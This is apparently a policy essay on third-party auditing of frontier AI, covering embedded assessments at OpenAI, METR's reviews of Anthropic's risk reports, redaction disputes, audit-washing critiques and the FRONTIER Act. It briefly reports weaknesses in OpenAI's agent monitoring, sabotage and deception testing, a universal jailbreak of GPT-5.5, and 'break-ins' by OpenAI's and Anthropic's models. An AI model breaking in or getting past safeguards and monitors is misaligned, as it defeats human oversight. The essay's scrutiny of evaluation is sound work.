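OpenAI had already tried embedded work that summer. For three weeks from 21 July, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at the company, working under escort on devices that could not leave the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations could not independently disclose those redactions, but they expected more openness in future.

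The November agreements allow more openness. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, publishing results and "cool off periods". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists material that assessors may receive, depending on their task, such as source code, training data and unfinished models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

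Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to Apollo's account of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

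The rule about conversations with employees is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account of a problem out of the report if no document mentions the problem. Readers will learn that the company refused to confirm something, but probably not what it was.

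OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Soon after the dismissals, an employee who knows something embarrassing to the company might well decide not to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

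OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The terms also fall short of the candid private conversations that the evaluators requested in their letter, but they are better on redactions than those of the summer's pilot.

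### Criticism that reached the public

Dependence on access has not kept METR from criticising the companies that provide it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating AI research and development was low. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised, among other things, Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the models. METR then prepared a second review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, and its verdict was still negative. The verdict meant that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be low, and did not imply that the risk was high.

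METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence from the public. Much of the argument in that section rested on the withheld evidence, which included internal tests and the full results of the staff survey.

METR had been milder in its reviews of a different danger, sabotage by the models themselves. In October 2025 it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and in March 2026 it agreed that the risk from a newer model was very low, though it called several supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). These reviews do not prove that METR was lenient, since the risk may really have been low.

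METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first of these reviews, gives a rare view of changes between drafts. It reports that an earlier version raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, while the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had revised its report in response to the criticism, so readers received a better risk report and a less critical review of it. The drop in issues is good if Anthropic fixed the faults but bad if it talked METR out of valid objections. METR wrote that the final report addressed many of the issues, but outsiders cannot examine the earlier drafts.

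METR also judged Anthropic's redactions in that review. It considered whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any important disagreement. It found the redactions justified. When METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information, the company added details to its public report.

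The two organisations clashed more sharply over redactions in November 2026. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress significantly in the next 12 months, but warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks.

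METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The published version was redacted and lacked most of the key evidence. METR wrote of this version that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. They therefore affected the findings as well as the support for them.

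Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on severe risks, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give others "a road map" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He added that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

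The safety argument is reasonable on METR's own view of the danger, because if AI development is accelerating dangerously, instructions for accelerating it further are dangerous too. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's business, and readers cannot tell which passages Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. McCandlish also said that this project began before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. The redactions may therefore be weak evidence of how Anthropic will treat METR's embedded team, whose terms allow redactions only in narrow categories.

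The headline finding is also an imperfect test of METR's independence. News that Anthropic was developing its models twice as fast might alarm the public but please investors, and the company was preparing to sell its shares on the stock market later that month. In its August risk report, Anthropic again called the risk from automated research "low", though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, says it did so with less conviction than before. METR's accompanying review of the report was less convenient for Anthropic than the headline finding. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

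### Findings that nobody sees

Developers have continued to work with METR after such criticism. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, all after its adverse review in May. OpenAI signed its November agreement less than three months after the Hugging Face report. These cases count against the prediction that developers will invite mild evaluators back and drop critical ones.

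METR is better protected than most evaluators against being dropped by a developer. Amodei named it as a suitable evaluator in a September essay, so dropping it after a critical report would have attracted attention. Hardly anyone would notice if a developer stopped working with an obscure evaluator.

Published criticism shows that unpaid evaluators sometimes embarrass the developers they assess, but not how often they withhold damaging findings. If readers see five such findings in a year, evaluators may have made five and published them all, or made twenty and published a quarter of them. METR's pilot of early 2026 had this uncertainty in its design, because any company could leave without the public being told. The pilot's report names four companies that took part, but readers cannot know whether a fifth began and withdrew.

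METR's admissions provide a little evidence on this question. METR describes influence on its tone, emphasis, comparisons and choice of which redactions to dispute, but not a reversed conclusion. It is probably sincere, but people are poor judges of their own bias, as the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents showed. It would also be unfair to infer from METR's openness that it has given way more than other evaluators, because an evaluator that had softened its reports further would have more reason to keep quiet about it.

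METR's assessments of freely downloadable Chinese models differ from its work with companies, much of which reviews internal safety arguments and confidential evidence. A difference in severity between the two would therefore not show the effect of access. Comparing the private and public versions of the same report would reveal more. Anthropic has METR's report of about 100 pages, and OpenAI has the 61 pages from its summer pilot. A court or regulator with the power to demand both documents could establish what the public versions left out.

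## Does auditing turn political questions about AI into technical ones?

Even an evaluator with complete access and full freedom to publish could not determine how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, or whether a company should build the model at all. Critics of auditing worry that a test score or certificate makes these questions look settled.

### What a 2 per cent failure rate leaves open

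Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 dangerous requests and the model gives useful help with ten of them, so its safeguards fail 2 per cent of the time. The model passes if the limit is 5 per cent and fails if it is 1 per cent. The evaluator does the same work in both cases, and the results don't show which limit to choose.

Whoever sets the limit on a model's failure rate has to consider how much harm the failures would cause. If N is the number of dangerous requests people make each year, f the failure rate and h the average harm from one failure, the expected annual harm is N × f × h. With 100,000 requests and a failure rate of 2 per cent, the model gives 2,000 dangerous answers a year. A society might accept 2,000 tips on petty fraud in exchange for a useful product, but not 2,000 on making a pathogen. The evaluator has measured only f. Estimates of N and h are partly guesswork, and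 even perfect estimates would not show whether the people who profit from a model should be allowed to impose that harm on others.

Deciding how to treat statistical uncertainty can also involve a value judgement, because it determines whether the developer or the public gets the benefit of the doubt. Suppose a model fails 10 times in 500 attempts, a measured rate of 2 per cent. Using the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, that result is consistent with a true failure rate between about 1.1 and 3.6 per cent. Under a limit of 3 per cent, the model passes if the regulator goes by the measured rate, but fails if the developer must show that the true rate is very probably below the limit.

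China has put numbers of this kind into an official standard. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). A generative AI model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those that it should answer. The second limit matters because stricter safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. Somebody has to decide which questions belong on each list, so the percentages are less neutral than they look. The rules behind the standard require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", so a model may need to refuse questions that users elsewhere would expect it to answer.

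Evaluators must also decide how hard to attack a model. Transformer reported that Britain's AISI took six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak" (a method that gets past the safeguards for many different requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem. Safeguards that take six hours of expert work to break might stop an amateur but do almost nothing against a foreign intelligence service, so the finding alone does not show whether they were good enough.

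Sometimes the mistake is in what a system is for, and a performance test will miss it. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs, not their medical needs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Researchers calculated that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have approved it.

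Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose a system's objective, who controls it, who gains from it or suffers from its errors, and how people can challenge its decisions. They accept that auditors should not make policy, but think an auditor should make the policy choice visible and leave others to dispute it. This would help, although an auditor paid by the company may rely heavily on the company's account of why it chose the objective.

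### Power on comfort and auditability

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument that auditing can reassure people without telling them much. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he examined how audits spread in Britain from the 1980s, when governments began to demand them of hospitals, schools and universities as well as companies. Power argued that faith in auditing had grown much faster than evidence that it worked.

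In his account, auditors usually inspect an organisation's own system for checking its work rather than the work itself, because that is cheaper and leaves a paper trail. Organisations therefore make themselves auditable by writing procedures, keeping records and setting targets that an outsider can verify. The paperwork may have little to do with what employees do, or employees may change their work to suit the paperwork. Either way, people who read the audit feel reassured but would struggle to say what the auditor had established. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more audits.

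Some AI assessments fit this description. A developer writes a policy on severe risks and then a report on how well it has followed the policy, and an outsider reviews the report. But critics can also challenge specific claims when the arguments are in writing. METR's adverse review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 is unlikely to have reassured many readers. Power's theory is also hard to test, because a reassuring audit may accurately describe an organisation that is doing well.

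In *Auditability in the digital age* (2026), Power considers audits that themselves depend on software. The essay offers what he calls "provocations" rather than case studies. He suggests that auditors will need algorithms to examine companies that run on algorithms, and that the audit could become one more app attached to the client's own systems. The auditor's evidence would then no longer be independent of the client. At the extreme, algorithms would check other algorithms while a less skilled human looked after the software. An AI evaluator who uses a developer's models to help assess that developer already faces a version of this independence problem, because a flaw in the models could affect both the product and the test.

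### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu use "audit-washing" to describe audits that let a company claim credit for good conduct without changing its behaviour. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, they warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it falsely reassures people and may excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce. They cite Google, which had to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme under a settlement with American regulators. One assessment suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against the company over its services.

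In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its civil rights record from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, they called some of the company's decisions on posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". The criticism made headlines, but Facebook did not have to act on any of it. Its chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all.

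Goodman and Tréhu accept that the auditors were independent. Facebook's payment had evidently not made their report favorable, but independence alone gave them no power over what happened next. The journalist Casey Newton made a different criticism, that even if Facebook adopted every recommendation, one man would still oversee the communications of 1.73 billion people a day. An audit of how well Facebook used its power was unlikely to address whether anyone should have that much power.

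The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, extended this objection in 2023, arguing that audits, impact assessments and access to company data were displacing remedies that would change the industry's structure, such as fixed prohibitions and action against monopolies. Audits mostly require companies to follow a process, which large companies can afford. AI Now cites Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who think that research on algorithmic fairness discourages people from asking whether a system would be just even if it "executes its task perfectly".

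Industry's preferences give AI Now's argument some support. At a 2022 congressional hearing, a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and endorsed voluntary frameworks. But those preferences don't show that lawmakers would have chosen prohibitions if nobody had offered them audits. Legislators can also do both, as the EU's AI Act does by banning some uses of AI and requiring assessments of others.

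AI Now does not reject all inspection. It contrasts broad audits with investigations by regulators who had a clear legal standard to apply, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago. Those investigators could also question executives. Goodman and Tréhu are more hopeful about audits in general, provided someone first settles who conducts them, what they cover, why and how.

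### Freedman, Scholl and the insulation of facts

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, believes a careful division of labour can keep technical bodies from making political choices. Governments would set the outcomes they want, and licensed independent verification organisations would test whether AI systems achieve them. According to Scholl, Freedman argued that this could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

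In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe most decisions about regulating AI, such as how far to trade safety for innovation, as choices between values rather than technical matters. They think only governments can make these choices legitimately, because a private body represents its members and not the public.

Scholl calls the hoped-for insulation from politics "fanciful". He points out that vaccines are safe, but that this has not protected them from politics. His example shows that good evidence does not end a political dispute, but not that separating tests from policy makes the tests worse. People who quarrel over vaccines are still better off with sound trials.

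Scholl's argument about incentives is more damaging, because it concerns whether verifiers' findings would be accurate. A verifier that competes for developers' business has reason to meet the government's minimum requirements as quickly and cheaply as possible. Scholl doubts that penalties would correct this, and notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. If clients' wishes affect which tests a verifier runs, commercial pressure can distort its findings even without political interference.

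Assigning verifiers at random would reduce that pressure, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that Freedman expects to improve the science of testing. Random assignment may leave more room for competition than Scholl suggests. In Gujarat, auditors the researchers assigned at random still earned more for more accurate readings, so they could compete on quality without competing for the factories' favour.

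### Can private regulators make AI more democratic?

Hadfield and Clark make the most ambitious case for private verification, because they present it as a cure for the problem that worries its critics. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and therefore leave the details to industry bodies, which then make political choices without answering to voters. For example, an international standards document on bias in AI offers statistical measures of unfairness, while judges and juries decide discrimination cases by weighing evidence and applying laws that the public can change.

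Hadfield and Clark propose an alternative in which a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and companies must buy oversight from a private regulator that the government has licensed. The regulators choose their own methods and compete on cost and efficiency, but each must achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark believe this would bring private investment into oversight technology while leaving the goals to public authorities.

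The scheme is most convincing where a government can count the results. Officials can compare accident rates, for example, without understanding how each car works. Hadfield and Clark also apply it to the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, where there may be no accidents to count before a catastrophe. A private regulator would have to provide "high confidence" that the model was "not vulnerable" to such misuse, and a panel of experts would decide what those words mean.

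This brings back much of the problem the scheme was meant to solve. Nearly everyone can support high confidence, but people may disagree about whether it means 90 or 99.9 per cent, and about how much legitimate research a developer should block to achieve it. If the experts settle these points in private, elected officials will have approved little more than a phrase. The public has a real opportunity to object if the experts publish a number and their reasons, and a legislature can overrule them.

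In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law that would have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, define acceptable risk. Hadfield explains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that CAISI would do this with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. This is more accountable than leaving the decision to the developer, because voters can replace the people who direct these agencies. But security agencies often keep their reasoning secret.

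Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and they cite the failures of the credit rating agencies and of the US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. They also accept that their model cannot create political will. They suggest that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, but this benefit may not apply to frontier AI, where a government could supervise the few developers directly. Hadfield answers that the necessary tests do not yet exist and that private investment would create them faster. Clark's employer is one of the companies that would choose and pay a private regulator, which is a reason to read the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

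### Have governments stepped back?

Prem's study of private security companies suggests three ways AI evaluation might take decisions out of politics: governments may hand over responsibility, critics may fall quiet, and public debate may narrow.

There is some evidence of the first in the United States. In *Fathom on Private AI Governance*, Freedman called federal legislation "unrealistic" and urged the states to create private bodies to govern AI. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a framework for evaluating frontier models, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described the framework as voluntary. The White House agreement that September was also voluntary. Hadfield and Freedman themselves warn that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules, though they give no example of this from AI.

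The same government also intervened directly. In June, within days of Fable 5's launch, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the model, citing national security. Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had released to the public. Anthropic disputed the danger and, according to Hadfield, had seen almost none of the government's evidence. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that members of both parties then asked for more information, and that Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill to make testing of frontier models mandatory. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also require verification of the most powerful models and let an attorney general ask a court to block a release.

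These events are unlike Britain's retreat from licensing security companies because the United States had no binding limits on frontier models to abandon, and interest in creating some grew as outside evaluation spread. There is also no documented case of a government dropping a planned limit on AI because private tests were available. The Fable dispute suggests an opposite danger. The government made the decision itself, but the public could hardly judge it without published evidence. A credible independent test would have made the decision easier to debate.

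### Have critics become evaluators?

Companies have recruited some of their critics. According to AI Now, Twitter hired several well-known ones for a team on ethical AI, then dissolved the team after Elon Musk bought the company. Murphy moved from a civil rights organisation to an audit that Facebook commissioned. Brundage left OpenAI and now works to build a market for audits.

They kept speaking out after they changed jobs. Murphy's report embarrassed Facebook, and Brundage still complains publicly that AI companies "kind of write their own rules", as The Decoder reported. Staff of several evaluators signed the open letter that demanded better terms from developers. But evaluators do become more guarded on some subjects, as METR did when it avoided comparing companies. Staff who work inside a developer also learn things they have promised not to publish.

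Prem at least had a count of campaigners' publications, but no such count exists for AI. A useful one would have to include organisations that refused to work with developers, and account for the surge of public interest in AI during 2026, which could hide a decline in criticism from the evaluators.

### Which risks get measured?

Evaluators concentrate on dangers they can turn into a test. Under the plans Hadfield describes, verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks but voluntary for everyday ones, such as a chatbot that steers a teenager towards self-harm. AI Now noticed that earlier audits of algorithms covered bias and threats to privacy but rarely dealt with whether a company had too much market power, which no test of a single model would show.

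Better auditing methods do not necessarily give the public more to discuss. In 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, on protected hardware that also hid the model's internal workings from AVERI. This solved the difficult problem of protecting a developer's model while keeping the evaluator's questions secret. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The project was a trial of the method, so a score may not have meant much, but the same method could produce regular reports that only developers read.

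This is good evidence that testing covers some risks much better than others, but weaker evidence that people have stopped discussing the rest. Whether to build more powerful systems was still a prominent question in June 2026, when Anthropic itself called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development.

### When findings start an argument

Some audits have brought technical matters into politics. AI Now has doubts about auditing but credits several audits with rallying campaigners. These audits include Gender Shades, a 2018 study of error rates in commercial facial analysis, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Both gave people numbers they could use to challenge systems that had previously attracted little public attention. Neither team had a contract with the companies it examined.

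Evaluators of frontier models have supplied similar material. Transformer used AISI's jailbreak to question whether OpenAI should have been so confident in GPT-5.5's safeguards. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed became part of an existing dispute about whether to slow AI development. In August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) cited the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a reason to pass the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on independent verification that Fathom supports. They also pointed out that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them, so outside evaluators deserve limited credit for that part of the debate.

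It is harder to show that any finding produced a law. Gottheimer announced his plans after the quarrel over Fable 5, which began with a government order, not an evaluator's published report. The Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Lawmakers had their own reasons to act and could use the findings as examples.

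## What do laws say about who chooses and pays AI auditors?

New York City's rules for bias audits and the EU's rules for platform audits both leave the company to choose and pay its auditor. The first laws and bills on auditing frontier AI mostly do the same, but several also have a public authority decide who may act as an auditor, which the older rules do not.

### How licensed verification works

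The best-known design is the independent verification organisation (IVO), which a government licenses to test whether developers achieve outcomes the government has set. Applicants for a licence explain how they would test this. Each developer chooses a licensed IVO, which examines the developer's models and practices and reports or certifies what it finds. In voluntary versions, a developer that passes usually gains some protection in lawsuits. An IVO that does poor work can lose its licence.

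Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents this as a separation between the company that builds a model, the body that tests it and the authority that sets the standard, although the company can still hire the body that tests its model.

The most detailed attempt to turn the idea into law is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It would create two kinds of audit.

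Every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor annually for a compliance audit, which would check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would not need a licence.

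An IVO would assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. The July text does not specify who pays the IVO. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* predicts that developers would typically select and pay verifiers under this bill and similar schemes.

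The IVO would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It sets no standard for weighing benefits against deaths. Applicants would propose their own benchmarks, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether these were adequate. Part of the political choice about acceptable risk would therefore be made through licensing.

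The bill gives IVOs several protections that today's evaluators lack. A developer must give an IVO the unredacted records it reasonably needs. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This makes it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before the government reads the report, although the bill does not forbid showing the developer a draft. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend work on the model.

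Under the bill, the developer publishes the report within 30 days and can remove trade secrets, but it must describe and justify each redaction. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who opt in, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report, no public official had that role. The public would gain less, because the bill exempts the material the government holds from freedom of information requests.

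### The measures compared

The two tables below cover the main American measures and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show they comply with the AI Act. The entries for the FRONTIER Act describe its July text.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Bill, not passed; revised version published | Developer | Developer may pay; fee cannot depend on result | No financial interest in each other; report discloses conflicts |
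| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | As above | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Not specified | IVO must show independence from the AI industry; regulations would set details |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Not established | Not established |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed; annual audits from 2028 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
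| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; SB 813 is voluntary for developers | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay market rates; fee cannot depend on result | No operational or management dependence; AB 1405 adds a state register with independence standards |
| Connecticut pilot | Law; voluntary | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | Not established |
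| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | Developer | Not established | Evaluators must be independent |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Developer | Developer hires the auditor | Not established |

| Measure | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Developer, which then sends it to federal and participating state officials | Summary and redacted report | No licensing authority |
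| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Under Secretary and developer simultaneously | Summary and redacted report | Under Secretary |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI | Not established | CAISI |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not specified for audits; agency and legislature receive yearly reports on IVOs' methods and funding | Criteria for IVOs; no duty to publish audit findings | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs |
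| Connecticut pilot | Not established | Not established | Consumer-protection department |
| EU Code of Practice | European AI Office, through the developer's report | Summaries where needed | No licensing authority |
| White House accord | Not established | Not established | No licensing authority; a board committee reviews the company's own compliance |

Every measure here whose selection rule is known leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. Only SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit expressly permit the developer to pay, but the words "retain" in the IVO provisions and "hire" in the accord suggest that the developer may pay under those too. Illinois's requirement of annual audits does not show who will choose the auditor, nor does the fact that a measure is compulsory.

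The June draft and the July bill differ mainly in who licenses auditors and which developers need a licensed one. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would have required all large frontier developers to retain an IVO licensed by CAISI. The bill requires IVOs only for the very largest, has the others use an unlicensed auditor, and moves licensing to the Under Secretary. In June, Fathom had criticised OpenAI for proposing that developers retain their own auditors, with no government licensing or rules on financial independence. The bill's compliance audit has the same licensing weakness, but it does ban financial interests.

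The EU code normally requires developers to bring in independent external evaluators, but it makes an unusual exception for shortages. A developer that searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, provided it takes the added uncertainty into account. This means that a release doesn't have to wait for an evaluator to become available, but also that developers lose little when evaluators are scarce.

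The accord will be the first of the American measures to take effect. The six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House announced these dates on 3 December, which left four weeks to find an auditor. Companies in a hurry are likely to turn to organisations they already know. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the official in charge, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. The companies could then influence both the standards and the choice of auditor.

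### Did California's bill fail?

The Senate approved the final text of SB 813 by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) both show it as law, and CIO Dive reported the signing in September. The AI Frontiers article's statement that the bill "failed this session" contradicts the legislative record.

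An early version of California's law would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. The signed law dropped this liability shield. Under it, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

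The resulting law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, and no developer has to use one. An IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what its audits found. The agency can withdraw an IVO's designation for reasons that include a conflict of interest. It must also convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, among others, to work on standards. The engineers know things that officials don't, but their employers may later hire the IVOs that the standards apply to.

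### What a certificate is worth in court

A legal benefit makes a favourable certificate more valuable, which gives the developer more reason to press for one. Let a be the yearly chance that a model causes harm leading to a lawsuit, D the damages at stake, w the victims' chance of winning if the developer has no certificate, and v their chance if it has one. The certificate then saves the developer an average of a × D × (w − v) per year.

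Suppose a developer faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a $5 billion claim, and that victims would win half the time if it were uncertified. If certification creates a presumption of reasonable care that reduces their chance of winning to 20 per cent, the certificate is worth $30 million a year to the developer. Complete protection from liability would be worth $50 million. If the audit is only one piece of evidence, as in California, and reduces the victims' chance to 45 per cent, it is worth $5 million.

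If a verifier refuses a certificate worth $30 million to its client, the client has a strong reason to try another verifier and can afford to pay much more for one that will grant it. In the earlier model of an auditor's incentives, this raises both the chance of dismissal and the yearly margin at risk. The certificate saves the most money for developers whose models are most likely to cause expensive harm, so the pressure to approve is greatest for the models that most need a strict verifier.

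If a certificate creates only a presumption that victims can rebut, a developer that expects lawsuits has some reason to choose a credible verifier. The victims' lawyers will attack the certificate, and one from a verifier known for careless work may not survive the challenge. Full legal protection removes that reason, because the certificate protects the developer however poor the verifier's work. Connecticut has chosen an intermediate position, in which certification helps a company in court but does not fully protect it.

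Voluntary schemes would attract few companies without such benefits. Fathom expects companies to opt in for "market advantage, legal clarity, and access to insurance". A compulsory scheme does not need to offer a reward. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and the July FRONTIER Act does not protect developers from lawsuits in return for their assessments.

The bill instead protects the verifier. If a catastrophic risk from a model materializes, people can sue the licensed IVO that assessed it only over deaths or serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Those who lost only property cannot sue the IVO, even though the bill counts $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe.

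The practical case for this immunity is that without it, small verifiers might be unable to insure themselves against claims of that size and might stay out of the market. Immunity also does little to weaken deterrence for small firms, since they cannot pay more than they are worth. But a company of Accenture's size could pay a great deal, and immunity would remove most of its financial reason to fear a lawsuit over negligent work.

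### Can losing a licence keep verifiers honest?

Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, answers the worry about developers choosing their verifiers by pointing to the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate. Fathom's Andrew Freedman also wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation and another supporter of the Act, says licensing verifiers is more flexible than writing technical standards into law.

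Licensing limits opinion shopping if the government can recognise weak methods when it reads an application. In the earlier example of a client choosing among honest auditors, the mildest of four had an average strictness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the government licenses only auditors above 0.5, and four qualify, the mildest will on average score 0.6. The developer can still choose an auditor milder than the average licensed one, which scores 0.75, but the damage is much smaller.

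The threat of revocation is harder to rely on. Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients and loses all of them if the government discovers a false report, which happens with probability p. If it instead issues a truthful adverse report, it loses one client with probability q. If V is the value of one client's future business, the expected losses are p × n × V for the false report and q × V for the truthful one. The verifier expects to lose less by telling the truth only if p is greater than q/n.

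If a verifier has 50 clients and an even chance of dismissal, a 1 per cent risk of discovery would balance the two losses. The risk has to exceed 12.5 per cent with four clients and 50 per cent with one. Licences therefore discipline verifiers best in a market with many customers, and frontier AI has few. The calculation does not include any other business that a disgraced firm would lose.

The bill gives the government ways to discover poor work before a disaster. The Under Secretary can read the unredacted report and supporting files, and can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. Such an assessment resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require that the checks be random or that a different IVO do them.

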